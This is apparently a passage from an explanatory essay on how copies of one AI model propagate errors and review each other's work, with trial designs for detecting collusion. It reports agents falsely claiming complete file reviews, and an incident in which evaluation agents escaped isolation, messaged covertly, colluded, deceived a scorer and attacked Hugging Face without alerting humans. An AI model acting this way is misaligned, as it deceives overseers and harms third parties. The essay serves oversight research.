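Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, from accounting to music notation. To measure damage without a correct answer for each edit, it pairs every instruction with its reverse. For example, one session splits an accounting ledger into a file for each kind of expense, and the next merges the files back into one ledger sorted by date. If both edits are correct, the merged ledger matches the original. A program written for each field compares the result with the original, so changing 200 grams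 of butter to 800 lowers a recipe's score, but rewriting it as 0.2 kilograms does not.

After 20 edits, the 19 models had lost an average of 50% of the content. The three best had lost an average of 25%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. The damage came mostly from a few severe errors rather than many small ones. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved almost everything, but even the best model met that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. Four models did slightly worse when given basic tools for reading and writing files and running code.

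Later pairs of edits did proportionally less damage, on average, than the first. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2% after one pair and 73.1% after ten. If every pair had preserved the same share as the first, the score after ten would have been 55%. One likely reason is that documents differ in difficulty, as tasks do in the series calculation. If half of the documents lose nothing and the other half lose 10% with each pair of edits, the average loss from the first pair is 5%. After ten pairs, 67% of the content remains, compared with 60% if every document lost 5% with each pair.

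Copies may also damage the same passages repeatedly, which adds little to the total damage. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs recurred. Laban and colleagues found that repeating one pair throughout caused less damage than rotating several, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

DELEGATE-52 may miss some of the errors that copies are most likely to share, because two errors from the same misconception can cancel out. Suppose one copy converts an annual premium for the year 2000 into a daily rate by dividing by 365, and the next copy converts it back by multiplying by 365. The result matches the original premium, so the benchmark records no damage, even though the daily rate was wrong because 2000 had 366 days.

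It does show that starting each step in a new session does not stop errors from building up. But no chain had a reviewer or mixed different models, so there is no way to tell how much of the 25% loss came from using copies and how much would have occurred with any models. The models also predate the strongest systems of late 2026.

A short trial would be a poor guide to how long a chain a developer can trust. GPT-5's score fell from 91.5% after two edits to 48.3% after twenty, and Kimi K2.5's fell from 91.1% to 64.1%.

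### One misinformed agent or a misinformed team

An error in the shared task description should do more harm than an error that reaches only one agent. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested this by inserting errors into six kinds of agent workflow, including sequences, debates and majority votes. They used three Qwen models of different sizes, but all the agents in a workflow ran on the same model, so they were again copies. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from several documents.

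When researchers put a factual error in the input that agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points when only one agent got the error. The largest model was the most accurate without inserted errors, but its workflows still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was in the shared input. The drop also depended on the workflow. With one of the smaller models, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% when all the agents could exchange messages, but only from 34% to 28% when agents gave feedback over a fixed number of rounds.

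The small drop after a local error is evidence that one agent's mistake will not usually spread through a team of copies. The other agents still had the correct input, which was mostly enough to limit the drop. In the insurer's story, a sub-agent that had the contract as well as the brief would be in a similar position.

Yu and colleagues also built a model, REPA, to predict how far an error will spread. It first estimates how much of the error in the task and in other agents' messages enters an agent's input. It then estimates how much of the error in that input appears in the agent's output. In simplified form,

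error in input = A × (error in the task and in earlier messages),

error in output = M × (error in input),

where A and M are tables of numbers that cover several kinds of error. REPA estimates both for each agent and then applies them in the order in which the agents work.

Suppose three agents work in sequence, there is a single kind of error, and each agent passes on 60% of the error in its input. The second and third agents get half their input from the task description and half from the previous agent's report. If the task description given to all three contains an error of size 1, their outputs contain errors of 0.60, 0.48 and 0.44. If only the first agent's task description contains the error, the outputs contain errors of 0.60, 0.18 and 0.05. The final error is about eight times as large in the first case, although the agents respond to errors in the same way in both cases.

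REPA ranked the experimental conditions by susceptibility to errors much better than a direct regression from the inserted error to the final output. Its average rank correlation with the measured results was 0.84, compared with 0.47 for the regression. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the effects, with average prediction errors of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. The predictions are about changes in content, as scored by another language model, and not about the probability that a task will fail.

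Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to the one agent that REPA picked out. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, while the amount of text processed rose by 16%. Giving an outside source to one agent in a chain can therefore help a team of copies considerably.

The paper does not compare copies of one model with a team of different models, so its results cannot show how much of the large drop comes from the shared weights rather than the shared input.

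Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, tested chains of different models and found that a chain can reduce errors. GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B answered questions in turn, and each later model saw the original question and all earlier answers. In chains of three, the average score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

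The score is an average over all the claims in an answer, so it can fall when a later model adds well-supported claims without correcting the false ones. Jamshidi and colleagues also did not run the same chains with copies of a single model, so the improvement may come from a second look at the question rather than from the mixture of models.

### Sixteen copies and the same bug

Carlini's compiler project shows how copies can get stuck on the same problem outside an experiment. Its 16 agents worked in parallel on shared code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. At first, each could pick a different failing test, but when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, they had no separate tests to choose from. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so the 16 agents achieved little more than one would have.

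This failure may have come from the structure of the task rather than from a misconception the agents shared. The kernel was a single large task, and the first bug that stopped it would have stopped any programmer. The agents could fix the bug, so they did not lack the knowledge. Sixteen different models working on the same code might have had the same trouble.

Carlini's remedy was to use GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files, and the agents' compiler handled the rest, which were chosen at random. If the kernel worked, the problem was not in those files. If it failed, the agent could hand more of them to GCC until it found the one causing the failure. Suppose the agents' compiler would mishandle five files, and each agent tries it on a random tenth of all the files. About 41% of the trials will fail, and four-fifths of those failures will involve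 only one of the five files, so different agents will tend to find different bugs.

GCC supplied correct results that did not depend on Claude, and using it let each agent work on a different part of the problem. Another copy of Claude could not have served as the reference, because its results would also have needed checking. The method missed some pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, and Carlini needed another technique to find them.

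He also warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Near the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones, so he added automatic tests that every change had to pass. The finished compiler could build the kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most collections, so copies can do substantial work together when outside tests catch many of their errors. The account covers one project with no comparison group, so it cannot show how a team of different models would have done.

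### What a parent reports about its sub-agents' work

A parent can also pass on an error about the work itself, such as a claim that its sub-agents read every file. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' final reports with records of what they and their sub-agents had read. The agents had to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payment service. A review was incomplete if there was at least one file from which no agent had seen a single distinctive line. An incomplete review was an overclaim if the agent claimed in its final report to have read everything, and misleading if the agent either made that claim or didn't mention the gap.

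In the main experiment, the agents chose whether to delegate. Among incomplete reviews by Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5, 24 of 43 runs with delegation overclaimed (56%), compared with 63 of 85 without it (74%). Runs with delegation were also incomplete much less often. But the agents delegated more on some tasks than on others, so these figures alone cannot show that delegation makes reports more accurate.

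A controlled experiment gave a more complicated result. Smyth and colleagues had three Claude and three GPT models perform the same reviews, and either required or forbade them to use sub-agents. They ran each condition 600 times.

| Result | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read at least in part | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
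| Incomplete reviews | 342 | 195 |
| Incomplete reviews that overclaimed | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Incomplete reviews that were misleading | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough and reduced explicit overclaims. It also reduced the share of all runs that were misleading, from 46% to about 31%, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, the parent was less likely to disclose the gap. This drop in disclosure came from the Claude models, since the GPT models misled in more than 90% of incomplete reviews with or without delegation. The incomplete reviews may also differ in difficulty between the two conditions, because delegation produced complete reviews in many cases that would otherwise have been incomplete.

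One possible explanation is that the parent does not know about the gap. It normally sees only its sub-agents' final messages, so it may combine several confident summaries without noticing that none of them covers a particular file. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite documentation for Claude Opus 5 in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on sub-agents' claims without verifying them. They also did not compare copies with sub-agents from another model.

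Across all the models in the main experiment, runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for runs that had opened every file. A parent can check such a claim against the record of file accesses, which does not depend on what any copy believes.

That record cannot show whether an agent understood what it read. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a mathematical proof with one defective step. Some runs approved the proof and, in their reports, restated the defective step correctly without mentioning the change. A parent agent that reads only the report sees a valid argument, although the file still contains the error.

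## Measuring shared failure in one system and testing for intent

A fresh copy missed 15% of the wrong answers in Tanveer's experiment and 73% of the planted errors in Song's. Miss rates vary so much between models and tasks that these figures are of little use to the insurer, which has to measure its own reviewer's miss rate on its own programs.

### A trial on the agent's own errors

The insurer first collects outputs from the agent's ordinary work, say 200 billing programs, before anyone has reviewed them. Customer complaints would be a poor substitute because they cover only errors that the current reviewer missed, so that reviewer's miss rate would be 100% no matter how good it is.

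Somebody then has to identify the wrong outputs using a check that does not depend on the model, such as bills an accountant has worked out from the contract and a real calendar. Suppose 40 of the 200 outputs are wrong and a copy passes 28 of them, a miss rate of 70%. If another copy had worked out the expected bills, ten of those 28 errors might have matched the shared false rule and counted as correct work. The insurer would then have recorded 18 misses among 30 errors, a miss rate of 60%.

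Each candidate reviewer judges all 200 outputs in new conversations, with the same instructions and documents, and without knowing which outputs are wrong. Other differences are easy to introduce by accident. The reviewers in Song's experiment had different system instructions as well as different weights, and the records show only which model Song requested, not which version answered. Eight of the 14 failed calls came from one of the ten conditions, so counting a failed call as a review that found nothing would have penalised that condition more than the others. The insurer should decide how to count failed calls before it sees the results. If its system installs a program whenever the review call fails, a failed call on a faulty program counts as a miss.

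Suppose the trial compares the copy with another model and gives these results.

| Result | Copy | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs passed, of 40 | 28 | 16 |
| Conditional miss rate (95% interval) | 70% (55–82%) | 40% (26–55%) |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 160 | 8 (5%) | 24 (15%) |
| Approved outputs that are wrong | 28 of 180 (16%) | 16 of 152 (11%) |
| Outputs still wrong if the agent repairs every caught error | 14% | 8% |

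Without review, 20% of the outputs would be wrong. The last row assumes that false rejections do no harm. In Tanveer's experiment, the writer spoiled 3 of the 18 correct answers that the copy had rejected. At that rate, the other model's 24 false rejections would spoil four more outputs, leaving 10% wrong instead of 8%. The copy's eight false rejections would spoil about one more, leaving about 15% wrong.

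The intervals give a plausible range for each reviewer's true miss rate. Their slight overlap at 55% does not necessarily mean that the trial failed to separate the reviewers, because the intervals are calculated as if the reviewers had judged different sets of errors, when both judged the same 40. A paired test accounts for this by using only the outputs on which the reviewers disagreed. In McNemar's test, the usual paired test for yes-or-no results, two equally good reviewers are each equally likely to be right on any of those outputs.

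If the copy also missed all 16 errors that the other model missed, the reviewers disagree on 12 wrong outputs, and the other model is right about all 12. If the reviewers were equally good, a split at least this uneven would have probability 0.0005. If they shared only four misses, they would disagree on 36 outputs, with the other model right about 24 and the copy right about 12. Equally good reviewers would produce a split at least that uneven with probability 0.065. The miss rates are 70% and 40% in both cases, so the insurer has to keep each reviewer's verdict on each output, not just the totals.

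The individual verdicts also show how much using both reviewers would help. If the reviewers shared 16 misses, adding the copy's review to the other model's would catch no more errors, but if they shared four, only 2% of outputs would still be wrong after repair.

Running each reviewer several times gives a better estimate of how often it passes each error, but doesn't add errors to the sample. Song ran 90 sessions per condition on 30 works, and so averaged the runs on each work and compared 30 pairs. Errors can also share a cause. If ten of the insurer's 40 errors come from the rule about century years, a reviewer with that false belief will probably miss all ten, and the intervals will understate the uncertainty. A more reliable agent needs a longer trial, because one that is wrong 2% of the time has to produce about 2,000 outputs to yield 40 errors.

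### Estimating the excess miss rate

The trial so far shows which reviewer is better, but not whether the copy does badly because it shares the writer's weights. To estimate the excess miss rate, the insurer has the other model write programs for the same 200 tasks. Suppose the other model also gets 40 wrong, and the copy misses 18 of these (45%) when it reviews them. The copy missed 70% of the writer's wrong programs, so its excess miss rate is 70 − 45 = 25 percentage points.

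A reviewer unrelated to either writer can show how much of the 25-point gap arises because the first model's errors are harder to catch. If this reviewer misses 50% of the first model's errors and 45% of the other's, difficulty probably accounts for five points of the gap and leaves the other 20 unexplained.

This estimate is much less certain than the miss rates because it combines four rates, each based on 40 errors. If those rates were independent, the 95% interval for the remaining 20 points would run from about −10 to 50. Narrowing it to 10 points either way would take about 370 errors from each writer. The insurer can therefore choose between two reviewers with a modest trial that measures miss rates and false rejection rates, but would need a far larger trial to establish that shared weights are the problem.

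The choice of tasks matters too. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems partly because each has a precise specification and one correct behaviour, and they considered problems unsuitable if most programs passed or most failed. That is sensible for studying how failures overlap, but if the insurer dropped its easiest and hardest tasks, it would be testing the reviewer on a different mix of work from the insurer's own.

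### Natural and planted errors

Planting errors takes less work than collecting them, because the person who plants an error already knows where it is. It also lets the insurer test rare and costly faults that may not occur in 200 outputs. But planted errors, as in Song's experiment, mainly test how carefully a reviewer reads, while natural errors also test what it knows. A person may also plant mistakes that the agent would never make. A copy could catch, say, 80% of the planted errors but only 30% of the natural ones.

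Natural errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. An agent working from the wrong calendar writes comments and tests that agree with it, so the program is consistent. Someone who plants an error by changing one line of a correct program often leaves a comment or test that contradicts the change, and a reviewer can then find the error without knowing which calendar is correct.

The insurer can measure the reviewer's miss rate with natural errors. If the review takes place in the writer's own conversation, those errors have to be fresh, because of the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. The insurer can also plant a few errors each month, preferably natural faults from old programs transferred to new ones, to check whether the reviewer has become worse after a change of model or instructions.

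### Tests that bear on intent

To find out whether a large excess comes from a shared misconception, unintended leniency or collusion, the insurer can repeat the review of the missed errors, changing one thing at a time.

| Change | Shared misconception | Unintended leniency | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide or change the apparent author | Misses stay the same | A label changes little, but moving the work out of the model's own turn reduces misses | Misses fall if the reviewer believes that a rival wrote the work |
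| Ask the underlying question separately | Wrong answer | Right answer | Right answer, unless the reviewer hides what it knows |
| Supply the missing fact | Misses fall sharply | Little change, unless the reminder draws attention to the fault | Little change, unless passing the fault would now look suspicious |
| Change what an approval would achieve | Misses follow difficulty | Misses follow difficulty and the work's place in the conversation | Misses follow the goal, even on easy errors |

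A model may recognise its own wording even when the author's name is left out. In a stronger version of the test, another model rewrites the comments and variable names but keeps the fault. Rewriting could make a fault easier to see, so the insurer should also rewrite programs by other writers and compare how the verdicts change. It should also check that small differences in wording don't alter the verdicts by themselves. Khullar and colleagues tested instructions such as "judge this fairly" and found that they made only minor differences.

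The insurer opens a new conversation and asks only the underlying question, how many days there were in 2000. A wrong answer on every attempt is good evidence of a shared misconception. A right answer is harder to interpret, because a model can know a rule and still fail to notice, without leniency or collusion, that line 212 of a program breaks it. Khullar and colleagues ruled out knowledge as an explanation by including 1,000 invented multiple-choice questions that had no answer, so no model could know more about one option than another.

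If the insurer adds the rule about century years to the reviewer's instructions and the reviewer then finds the fault, the reviewer may not have known the rule, or it may have known the rule and only needed a hint about where to look. One control is to add several true rules at once, most of them irrelevant to the fault. A reviewer that already knew the rule should benefit less from the list than one that didn't.

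A test for a goal changes what an approval would achieve but keeps the program the same. The instructions might include a warning that the insurer will replace the model if too many programs fail review. A reviewer that is trying to keep its model in service should then pass more faults. But mentioning high stakes may also change how carefully a model reads, or the reviewer may take the warning as a hint that the insurer wants programs approved. In a second version, the insurer threatens to replace the model if too many faults get through. A reviewer that is protecting its model should now become stricter, whereas one that reads more carefully under pressure should do so in both versions. The share of unrelated reviewers that miss a fault can measure its difficulty. It would be suspicious if the copy passed faults that the other reviewers found easily, and only when approval helped its model.

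In the example, these tests might explain many of the copy's 28 misses and leave the rest open. Suppose the copy answers the underlying question wrongly for 19 of them, and catches 17 of those 19 once it has the relevant rule. Those 17 probably came from shared misconceptions. In the nine cases where the copy knew the rule and still passed the fault, the cause could be inattention, leniency or collusion. A paired test on nine cases can detect only a drastic change, because at least six verdicts would have to change in one direction and none in the other for the p-value to fall below 0.05. Some verdicts will also change from run to run by chance, so the insurer has to repeat the unchanged review for comparison.

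These tests are weaker if the reviewer recognises them. An isolated question about leap years or an unusual threat in the instructions could reveal a test. A colluding reviewer might then reject every faulty program to look honest, or deliberately answer the leap-year question wrongly to look ignorant. Natural errors in ordinary work are harder to recognise as a test, because nobody knows they are errors until the outside check finds them. The insurer can compare the miss rate on such work with the rate in an obvious trial. A shared misconception should produce about the same rate in both. A higher rate in ordinary work would fit collusion, but it would also fit a reviewer that tries harder when it thinks it is being tested.

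A model's written reasoning can give more direct evidence of a goal, although a model doesn't have to write down its reasons. Investigators had records of this reasoning for a large incident in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

During an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability, agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to keep apart found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning.

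About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The messages show deliberate cooperation. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Agents developed rules for claiming, pausing or vetoing work, and in many cases followed them. One agent asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and dropped the idea when another vetoed it as social engineering.

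The best evidence that agents favoured one another is that some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Several called this altruistic, and one reasoned that "we should obey collective". The sacrifice was sometimes smaller than it looks, because many volunteers believed they could no longer pass anyway. Even so, copies that merely made the same mistake would not recruit one another for such experiments. The behaviour meets the definition of collusion because the agents knowingly helped one another towards a shared goal of tricking the program that scored their tasks.

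The agents also shared a false belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained an answer improperly. They concluded this after reading a published description of the evaluation, but OpenAI had not implemented that check. The agents had found a shortcut to the answers within hours and, by METR's account, could have passed by submitting them. Instead, they spent days using deception to try to get past the nonexistent check. A group can therefore both collude and share a misconception, and here the misconception gave the agents much of their reason to collude.

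Common training may explain why so many agents were ready to cooperate. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised other channels when that tool was switched off, and training reinforced the habit. In one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. OpenAI believes the habit began as a generalisation from use of the official tool.

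METR found signs of shared tendencies as well. Two agents came up with personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second having seen the first. Agents also immediately understood very terse messages, which METR thinks may be because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Copies facing the same problem would be expected to produce parallel inventions without any agreement, whereas assignments, vetoes and recruitment require communication.

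Training can produce a disposition to collude, so explaining the behaviour by training does not rule out collusion. The account of the training comes from OpenAI itself. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should ask both whether instances colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR investigated the first question, but the second was outside its scope.

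Some of the tests for intent can be applied to the records. Ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation, because agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and continued anyway. Difficulty clearly mattered, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. But this doesn't show whether the agents cheated because of the difficulty itself or because they had a goal of passing, since an agent with that goal also has most reason to cheat when it cannot succeed honestly.

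Offering the agents the same cooperation with an unrelated model would show whether they favoured copies in particular, but nobody has reported that experiment. OpenAI withdrew the research model after the incident, and neither METR nor OpenAI's researchers could query it. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the agents evidently did not need identical weights to cooperate. METR also mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents.

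The incident is only indirect evidence about reviewers, because none of these agents was assigned to check another's work. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what others were doing, but none that did. They may have been shielding the other agents, but some reasoned that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. A reviewer instructed to report faults might behave differently.

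METR's analysis also relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available, so these copies searched and summarised most of them. They often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another copy to look again, it replied that the first analysis may have overstated the concern. METR saw no specific sign that either copy had misled it on purpose, but could not rule out that the model had lied elsewhere in the analysis.
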